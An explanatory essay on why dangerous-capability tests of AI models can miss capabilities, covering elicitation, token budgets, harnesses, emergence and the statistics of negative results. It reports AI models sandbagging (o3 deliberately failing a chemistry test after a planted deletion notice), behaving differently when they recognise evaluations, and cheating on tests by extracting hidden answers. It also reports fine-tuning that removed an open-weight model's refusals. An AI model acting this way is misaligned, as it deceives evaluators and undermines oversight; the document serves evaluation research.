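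Greenblatt and colleagues warn, based on their results with poor examples, that a test may understate a model's abilities if the model is fine-tuned on answers from a weaker one. In 2024, Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude model. The same problem will affect tests of any skill at which a model has surpassed the people who write the demonstrations.

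The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes a 2026 experiment that tested this situation directly. Researchers from the MATS program, Redwood Research, Oxford and Anthropic trained a model to give plausible wrong answers, then had a second team try to restore its performance with help from much weaker models. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to get higher scores from the weak grader without getting more answers right. Training the model to imitate the weak helper's answers recovered 85 to 94 per cent of performance in most cases, but only 40 per cent on mathematics with the weakest helper. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88 to 99 per cent.

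Converting these shares of performance into a miss rate takes another step. Suppose Heron could break into 19 of the 30 practice servers. Testers who recovered 88 per cent of its ability would see about 17 successes and correctly place it above the pass mark of ten, while testers who recovered 40 per cent would see about eight and miss it. But a model that could only just reach the pass mark would score about nine even with the better method, and would also be missed. The same elicitation method therefore has a low miss rate for models far above the threshold and a high one for models just above it, and models near the threshold are usually the ones a developer most wants to classify correctly.

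### An auditing game

In those experiments, the team doing the elicitation knew that there was something to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) removed that knowledge in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute, working with people from FAR.AI and Anthropic, prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had to identify the models that were underperforming on purpose.

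In the first 160 hours, the team could read the models' answers, inspect their internal activity and vary the prompts, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three harmless models, and named the other sandbagger as the only model fit to deploy. In a second phase of 80 hours, the team could also train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one of the harmless models, but its confidence that the sandbagger it had flagged earlier was hiding something fell from 93 to 49 per cent, so it ended with two correct out of five.

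The team caught one sandbagger out of two in each phase, which is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from so few models and a single team of auditors.

The researchers later found that training the sandbagging models on one correct demonstration of a task restored all of them to full performance. The auditors had run out of time to try this on the hacking exercise where the second sandbagger was holding back, and they would probably have caught it if they had tried. The same training also raised the scores of some harmless models, so it is a poor way to tell which models are sandbagging. But capability testing only has to measure the score a model can reach, so a harmless model's extra points reflect better elicitation, as long as the demonstration hasn't taught the skill from scratch.

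How far these results apply to real models is uncertain. Researchers had deliberately hidden the abilities, which were mostly in mathematics, science questions and programming, and both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model. A capability that a model conceals for its own reasons might be harder to draw out. It might also be easier to spot, since auditors can read the plan if the model works out its deception in readable reasoning.

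### Whether models hold back in practice

There is some evidence that models deliberately underperform on tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3, while taking a chemistry test, came across a note the researchers had planted saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. The experiment shows that a model can do this when given a reason, but not how often models do it unprompted.

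A model must notice a test before it can adjust its behaviour to it, and researchers call this evaluation awareness. In tests by the UK institute that O'Brien cites, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Testers who search transcripts for such remarks would therefore underestimate evaluation awareness, and by more than with the older model. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that they could lower their scores on dangerous-capability tests because a person told them to or because they chose to.

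The first systematic attempt to measure models' awareness of being tested asked them to judge whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that that study left open whether the results would hold with other prompts and transcript collections, and offers tools for varying both.

Not every case of awareness should be counted as a miss, either. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in roughly comparable real use. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Much seemed to depend on what the model thought the test was for. Models respected the warning 61 per cent of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but 23 per cent when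 they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. However, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and admittedly tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on one task, but in only 7 per cent when a line in the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The line made almost no difference to the previous version's behaviour.

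Both results are about inclination, so they give no miss rate for capability tests. They do suggest one way a test could miss a capability without any intent to deceive. If a model mistakes a hacking exercise for a test of whether it refuses to hack, it may do poorly because it thinks the testers want it to.

Testers may be able to recognise deliberate underperformance from a very low multiple-choice score alone. Psychologists use this method to examine people suspected of faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 12 or lower would happen by luck only about once in a thousand tests, so a person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried the method on small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour particular answer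 positions rather than avoid the correct answers, so their scores didn't reveal the underperformance. A very low score would still be evidence of deliberate underperformance, but an ordinary score doesn't rule it out.

The difficulty is worst when the capability being tested is the ability to recognise a test or act unnoticed. Google DeepMind had argued that because one of its models failed tests of situational awareness and stealth, it could not scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that a model with those abilities could fail such tests on purpose, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. The reviewers treat the scores as lower bounds on what the model can do. They also count the eleven tests of situational awareness as only about three distinct ones, which is another instance of the shared-miss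 problem. The circularity matters less for biology or hacking, because a model could have those skills without being able to tell when it is being tested.

### Correct answers marked wrong

A model can also do everything right and fail because the test is faulty. Testers can estimate this part of the miss rate without a list of capable models, but they need experts who can judge whether an answer marked wrong was correct.

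OpenAI did something like this with SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model writes a fix, and hidden automated tests check whether it works. Developers widely used the benchmark to track progress in software engineering, which OpenAI also tries to forecast under its Preparedness Framework. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

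OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 per cent of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5 per cent, the checks required implementation details that the problem description never mentioned. One, for example, only accepted solutions containing a function with a particular name. In another 18.8 per cent, the checks required features that nobody had asked for.

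The 59.4 per cent applies only to these difficult problems and amounts to about 82 of them, or 16 per cent of the full set. A model that solved everything correctly, but in its own way, might therefore have scored about 84 per cent. The best published result at the time was 80.9 per cent. If a developer had set a capability threshold of 85 per cent on this test, no model could have reached it through skill alone, and repeating the round would have produced the same miss every time.

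Contamination caused an error in the other direction. Every leading model that OpenAI examined had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. The two errors don't usefully cancel out, because contamination raises the scores of models that saw the answers, while faulty checks lower the scores of those that didn't. A capable model trained on cleaner data could therefore rank below a weaker one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports independent runs of the benchmark, also rates it "Flawed".

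Three experts had already reviewed each of these problems in a 2024 quality check. Hacking and biology tests probably contain similar faults, since fewer people are qualified or permitted to review them. An audit of the answers marked wrong would show how many were correct, but not how many more the model would have got right with better elicitation, such as better tools or prompts.

### A trial that could easily have missed a doubling

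When people are part of the test, researchers can use a standard statistic, the trial's power, to calculate something very close to a miss rate. Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, so one minus the power is the probability that the trial will miss it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which involved 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, while 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet-only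 group.

So few people succeeded that the trial is only weak evidence that AI didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With the rates they actually saw, they calculated that the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent) and 73 per cent power to detect a tripling (a rise to about 17 per cent). It would therefore have missed a real doubling 64 per cent of the time and a real tripling 27 per cent of the time. By a rough calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling.

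The confidence interval for the main result is correspondingly wide, running from AI users being about a quarter as likely to succeed as the others to their being 2.6 times as likely. The less demanding measures tend to favour the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Counting partial progress makes such a trial more sensitive with little extra effort, but it is weaker evidence of whether novices can finish the job.

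Statistical power accounts for chance in who succeeds, but not for how well the participants used the models. They had four hours of training with AI, and 40 per cent of those in the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The models tested were also soon out of date. The last session was on 22 August 2025, four days after the newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, became available to the participants. The paper appeared in February 2026, the same month as OpenAI's verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex. A trial on this scale takes longer than the interval between major models, so even a much larger one would have produced results about models that developers had already replaced.

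### What a negative result is worth

Suppose that a developer has somehow settled on a miss rate. How much reassurance does a negative result then provide? That depends on how likely the capability was before the test. Let π be this prior probability, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the capability despite testing negative is

- π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

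The numerator is the share of all models that are capable but missed, and the denominator is the share that test negative, whether or not they are capable.

If a test has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a developer who thought beforehand that there was a 30 per cent chance of the capability is left with a probability of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.665), or 12 per cent, after a negative result. A second developer who started at 60 per cent is left with 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.38), or 32 per cent, which is higher than the first developer's estimate before testing. The table gives the remaining probability for other cases, with the false alarm rate held at 5 per cent.

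| Prior probability | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 30% | Miss rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 30% | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| 60% | 14% | 32% | 49% |
| 90% | 49% | 74% | 85% |

As models improve, a developer moves down the table. A negative result on hacking added little information about a model that could barely write a working program, because almost everyone expected it. For the successor of a model that came close to the threshold, the prior probability that it has the capability is much higher, so the same negative result should be less convincing. Nobody can measure the prior either. It is a judgement based on earlier models, related skills and the general trend, and reasonable people may disagree about it by a factor of two.

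When rounds repeat, a developer that doesn't know the miss rate can't simply use its average estimate for every round. Suppose it thinks its test is equally likely to have a miss rate of 10 per cent or 60 per cent. For a single round, it can use the average, 35 per cent. For two rounds, it should average 0.1² and 0.6², which gives an 18.5 per cent chance that both miss a capable model, because a test that misses often in one round will probably miss often in the next. Squaring 35 per cent would give only about 12 per cent, because that treats the misses as independent. With a prior of 60 per cent that the model is capable, two negatives in a row leave a probability of about 24 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if misses were independent.

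The formula also shows how much tests must improve. To bring a prior of 60 per cent down to 12 per cent, a developer needs a miss rate of under 9 per cent instead of 30. If the prior is 90 per cent, it needs a miss rate of about 1.4 per cent. To establish a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would have to test about 209 models known to be capable and catch every one, according to the sampling bound from the beginning of this section.

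## Why the measured capability of one model does not stay fixed

Any list of capable models needs a rule for which models belong on it. In one version of the earlier example, Heron failed its March test only because it couldn't run the code it wrote. Whether it was "capable" in March therefore depends on which tools and how many tries the rule allows.

It helps to write a test score as a function of three things:

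- score = S(w, e, b)

Here w stands for the model's weights as the developer finished them, e for the elicitation and b for the computing budget. The budget is part of elicitation, but it has its own letter because testers can easily vary it. A capability is present for a given e and b if the score reaches the threshold. A statement that a model had a capability is therefore incomplete unless it includes e and b.

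The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got in a testing round and the score the same model would get with better elicitation. It equals S(w, e\*, b\*) − S(w, e, b), where e\* is the better method and b\* is the larger budget. Testers know only the score from the round. They learn the other score when somebody finds the better method, which may be after the model's release.

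*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on post-training enhancements, meaning any gain in capability added after the main training run. To compare them, it estimates how much more training computation an unenhanced model would have needed to score as well. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation. On those benchmarks, the enhancement was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold, while the fine-tuning used only about 0.1 per cent as much computation as the original training.

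Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues could quantify were worth a factor of more than five. They ran no experiments, and they don't put much confidence in any single figure. The figures are also old. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning into the models, so a tester today can't get the same gain by adding it again. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of what testers can still add.

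### Fine-tuning a model to be as dangerous as possible

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the model using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

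The gains in biology were large. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. But the fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had built training data specifically for that task.

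Hacking performance barely improved. The score on professional capture-the-flag challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and every version scored zero on the emulated networks unless it got hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. A web browser didn't help much either, because the model didn't try to use it in 74 per cent of cases and found something useful in 4 per cent. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly or gave up too soon, and extra training on hacking didn't fix that.

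So the same attacker, with the same weights and money, gained a great deal in biology and almost nothing in the other field. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and an ordinary round can include both at far lower cost. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach its High threshold in either field.

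Persuasion seems to respond more strongly to fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes experiments in which small open models trained specifically to persuade rivalled much larger ones. The training raised persuasiveness more than extra size did. A developer that tests only the general-purpose version of a small model would miss this gain.

### Better software around the same model

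For the same report, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model. They rewrote its instructions, gave it better access to a command line and reorganised how it handled long tasks. Its success rate on AISI's hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up also needed about 13 per cent as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the original to reach a 25 per cent success rate. An attacker with the improved software could therefore make nearly eight attempts for what one attempt cost before.

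In late 2024, the best outside software raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, by almost 40 per cent compared with a minimal set-up. The difference has since shrunk. AISI can't tell whether models now need less help, the benchmark has become too easy, or the software takes time to catch up with new models.

A model's measured capability sometimes depends almost entirely on its access to tools. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests how well models judge scientific ideas. On one family of tasks, accuracy was close to zero when models answered directly and about two-thirds when they could search a fixed collection of evidence. A tester who had seen only the first result might have reported that the models couldn't do these tasks.

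### More computation per attempt

Testers usually cap how many tokens a model may use on a task, because long runs cost money. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported the effects of raising this cap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Runs with the 50 million token budget cost around $10 on average and never more than $60.

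AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up published in July, expressed the effect as a time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the best models had an 80 per cent time horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably less reliable, since AISI had explained in May that without the low token cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the cap partly to compare models over time.

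Token caps affect long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A complete attack on The Last Ones, one of its simulated corporate networks, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished one with a cap below 30 million tokens. Testers who capped a round at 10 million would have seen no complete attack, however often they repeated it.

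An attacker needs no special skill to benefit from giving a model more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59 per cent on simulated networks when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

Other tasks benefit less from extra computation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens, and reused AISI's hacking data for ten models, some of which were among the six. They let models submit answers many times and, in one version of the experiment, told them whether each answer was right. Bigger budgets helped in mathematics and command-line work, but performance on medical advice levelled off early. This fits AISI's explanation that extra computation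 helps most where a model can check its own work. Laboratory work offers no such quick check, so a biology test that tells the model when it is right gives it an advantage that an attacker wouldn't have.

The evidence on long runs is mixed. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten leading models plateaued as their runs grew longer. That study did not use the techniques AISI used to compress a model's earlier work and make room for more, which may explain part of the disagreement. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed models up to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but that each tenfold increase in tokens eventually brought a smaller gain. Past that point, starting several fresh sessions was more efficient than prolonging one.

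### What the model can remember

GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out without instructions. The games show how much a test's software can matter on long tasks, though they don't test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI found in the transcripts that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long.

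OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test that kept the model's reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but its own products use these settings, so the higher figure is closer to what a customer would get.

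The benchmark's organisers then tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both results on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, in which it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. The scores below are for several settings of how much the model reasons before it acts.

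| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the amount of reasoning changed the result by 45 points with the Standard harness, but by about three with the adapter. Testers therefore can't add the gain from reasoning measured in one set-up to the gain from memory measured in another. The run that scored 99.9 per cent also cost less (about $19,000) than the run that scored 62.7 per cent (about $26,000).

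ARC Prize publishes both figures because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, which makes comparisons fair, while the adapter shows what a model does with the features its developer built for it. The adapter figure is usually the relevant one for a dangerous-capability round, since an attacker has no reason to give up those features.

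### Several models or agents together

Testing models one at a time can also miss what they can do in combination. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas but poor at carrying them out, and another with the opposite strengths. An attacker might use both to get past obstacles that neither model could overcome alone.

There are far fewer measurements of the gain from combining models. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) compared 21 language models on 16 benchmarks and found that combining several models and runs did substantially better than single models. It also warns that counting a question as solved if any model got it right exaggerates the gain. If ten models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be correct about 94 per cent of the time, but a user who didn't know which guess to trust would do no better than with a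 single model.

Wallace and colleagues had many copies of their fine-tuned model answer biology questions and took the most common answer, but the scores did not improve. However, voting is a simple way to combine models. Neither study measured a team of agents that divide up a long attack and pass work to each other, which is the case a developer would most want to know about.

### When the model cheats

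The same recorded runs can also produce very different results depending on how testers score them. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests would check.

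| How METR treats a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| as a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| as no data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as a success | over 270 hours | |

Counting every cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Leaving the cheats out removes several of the longest tasks, which provide most of the information, and makes the interval around the estimate too wide to be useful. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. That is plainly wrong if the capability being measured is software engineering, but if it is hacking, finding a hole in the test environment looks more like a demonstration of the skill.

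METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend. It also thought the wording of the prompts affected how often the model cheated, so different instructions might have changed all three results.

### Testing one version and releasing another

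Even the weights may differ between the tested model and the released one. Developers keep training a model until shortly before launch, and thorough testing takes time, so testers often work on an earlier checkpoint. Wallace and colleagues ran all their experiments on a near-final version of gpt-oss. They describe its final capabilities as similar to those of the released model, but caution that the scores are not exactly comparable with those in the model card.

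Two checkpoints can share a name but differ in capability, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones when AISI first evaluated it in April 2026. Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint, and McFadyen and colleagues note that it was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish. Anyone who assumed the April result applied to every version of Mythos Preview would have underestimated the later one.

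Testing the wrong version of a model can also make progress look slower than it was. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later checkpoint but plotted its score at the original release date, which may make those models look stronger than they were at launch.

Some rounds avoid the problem because the evaluator has the final checkpoint, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a version with fewer restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum reports that where this isn't possible, some developers test a nearby checkpoint and then use automated measurements to check whether the model has changed much since. It says these techniques are not yet reliable, so developers assume capabilities may have grown in the meantime.

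### Why a miss rate doesn't carry over to the next model

A test's sensitivity depends on which models count as capable. Suppose a developer calls a model capable if it passes with 50 million tokens per task. The developer knows of 50 such models, and its lower-budget test catches 40 of them, for a sensitivity of 80 per cent. When the developer raises the reference budget to 100 million tokens, ten more models pass, all of which the lower-budget test had missed. That test's sensitivity falls to 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent, although the test itself has not changed.

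The test's sensitivity may also fall because the models change. If last year's models gained nothing from tokens beyond the first 5 million, a 10-million-token cap would not cause the test to miss anything they could do. But if a newer model solves some tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, a test with the same cap will miss those tasks every time it is run. AISI found that newer models do gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

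A correction for testing at a low token budget can go out of date within a year. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every five months at the low budget, it would grow about fivefold in a year, compared with about fourteenfold at the high budget. A developer that applied last year's correction to its low-budget results would now underestimate the high-budget horizon by a factor of about 2.7.

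That is probably the pessimistic end. AISI also reports that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours with the larger budget, a factor of six. At the current frontier it rises from two hours to 14, a factor of seven, so the correction would have been only slightly too small. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, so a single correction wouldn't fit every test.

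### Old model, new method

When a later round comes out positive, the developer usually has both a new model and a new way of testing. The way to separate their effects is to run all four combinations. Suppose Heron's developer kept the March checkpoint and the March software, and that it obtains these results out of 30 servers, with ten as the pass mark:

| | March method | September method |
|---|---|---|
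| **March model** | 2 | 8 |
| **September model** | 5 | 19 |

The published score rose from two to 19. When tested with the new method, the old model breaks into eight servers, which is still below the pass mark. This suggests that the capability emerged between rounds, rather than being missed by the earlier test.

The bottom left result shows that if the company had kept its March method, the September model would have scored five and wrongly passed as safe, even though the March round was right about the March model.

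The new method adds six servers on the old model and 14 on the new one, so no single number gives its share of the rise. Of the 17 added servers, three come from the new model alone, six from the new method alone, and eight appear only when the company uses both. A company that credits all 17 to the new model will overestimate how fast capability is rising, and one that credits them all to better testing may see no reason to test sooner next time.

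Eight successes are also close to ten. If the March model could break into 40 per cent of such servers, it would still score eight or fewer about 9 per cent of the time, so the company should repeat the test before relying on the result. It should also check that the September method isn't tailored to the September model, which would put the March model at a disadvantage.

The ARC-AGI-3 results cover three of the four combinations of two models and two harnesses. Press coverage, including TNW's, widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two had used different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent. The missing result is Sol's score with the adapter on the same games. If the roughly threefold gain that OpenAI found on the public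 games carried over, Sol would score about 22 per cent, and most of the improvement would still come from the new model.

The opposite might be true of another model. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. If independent testers confirmed this on the same games, it would mean that Opus 5 had the ability all along and that the test with the low score missed it. The claim needs that confirmation because it promotes the company's product.

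### Naming the attacker

A developer may still be able to reach a verdict even though capability depends on method and budget and a better method could always turn up. It doesn't need to know what a model could do with unlimited help. It can name an attacker, give its testers that attacker's skills and money, and see whether they succeed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching elicitation to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, and Wallace and colleagues did so in detail. McFadyen and colleagues add that high-budget results are informative about well-resourced attackers, and low-budget results about everyone else.

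This makes the question answerable, but it also shows that some common tests set token caps that don't match the budget of anyone a developer should worry about. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is useful for comparing models, but a run of 50 million tokens costs about $10, which almost any serious attacker could afford. A seven-figure sum would pay for at least 100,000 of the longer runs.

But attackers are limited by more than money. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional hacking challenges at least once. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on private computers might well make that many, since nobody sees the failures. Against a live company network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably give the attacker away. The two attackers may have the same skills and money, so the budget has to include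 how many times an attacker can fail before being detected.

Testers also have to be at least as good as the people they imitate. OpenAI's team had better training methods than almost any attacker, but Wallace and colleagues say the team's software was basic and its training data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real systems. An attacker who was worse at training but better at building hacking tools might have got further. Tests that imitate a specific attacker also don't cover a model acting for its own ends.

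Attackers can also get more out of the same model as time passes. Suppose a developer tests for an attacker who can afford 10 million tokens per attempt. If the price per token falls to a fifth, the same budget buys 50 million, which would put another 8 per cent of AISI's tasks from March within reach. Good software also spreads, so a skill that only a few attackers had at release may be available to thousands a year later. The Frontier Model Forum suggests allowing room for such improvements or treating results as valid for a limited time. When that time runs out, a company can restrict a model on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, which people will be able to combine with methods that didn't exist when it was released in August 2025.

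A verdict on what a particular attacker could do with a model needs to state the attacker's budget, their tolerance for failure and the date. Reporting the whole curve of success against computation, as AISI recommends, also lets readers look up the result for attackers with other budgets. If the curve has levelled off, the result also holds for richer attackers who use the same method. If it was still rising when the testers stopped, the score is only a lower bound for attackers who can pay for more computation.

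## Whether capabilities arrive gradually or suddenly from one model to the next

When a model's success rate is still rising as its budget grows, testers know it could do more. Developers would like a similar warning about models they haven't trained yet. Suppose Heron and its successors break into two, four, seven and 12 of the 30 practice servers. If the alert threshold is five servers and the pass mark is ten, the third model sets off the alert one round before the fourth passes. But if Heron breaks into two servers and its immediate successor into 19, that successor reaches both marks in the same round, so the alert gives no advance warning.

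### Abilities that small models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It gives dozens of examples in which performance stays close to guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. The GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much computation to reach the same point, so even an accurate threshold for one family of models would not have reliably predicted the threshold for another.

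The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's basic design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the computation, so the failure was less permanent than that explanation made it seem.

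Some elicitation methods also start to work only on larger models. Asking a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only once models were trained with about 10²³ operations, and fine-tuning on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A tester who dropped either method after seeing no benefit on a small model would have under-elicited the next, larger model.

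### Ten steps and one score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as the model grows. If the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N, with constants c > 0 and α < 0, the model gets a single token right with probability

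- p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and gets all L tokens of an answer right with a probability of roughly

- accuracy = p(N)^L

The second formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false but close enough to reproduce the published curves. The same arithmetic applies to a ten-step task if testers count only complete successes. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the whole task in 11 per cent of its attempts (0.8¹⁰). At 95 per cent per step, it completes the task in 60 per cent of them.

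| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | All ten right | Chance of no success in 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% | 83% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% | 42% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% | 3% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% | almost none |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | almost none |

A company that tested three successive models with per-step accuracies of 60, 70 and 95 per cent on 30 multi-step tasks might well report zero, one and 18 successes. Anyone who saw only those scores would conclude that the third model had acquired a new ability, but the average number of steps completed would have shown steady progress.

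Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, accuracy on problems with longer answers jumped suddenly as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, scored above chance.

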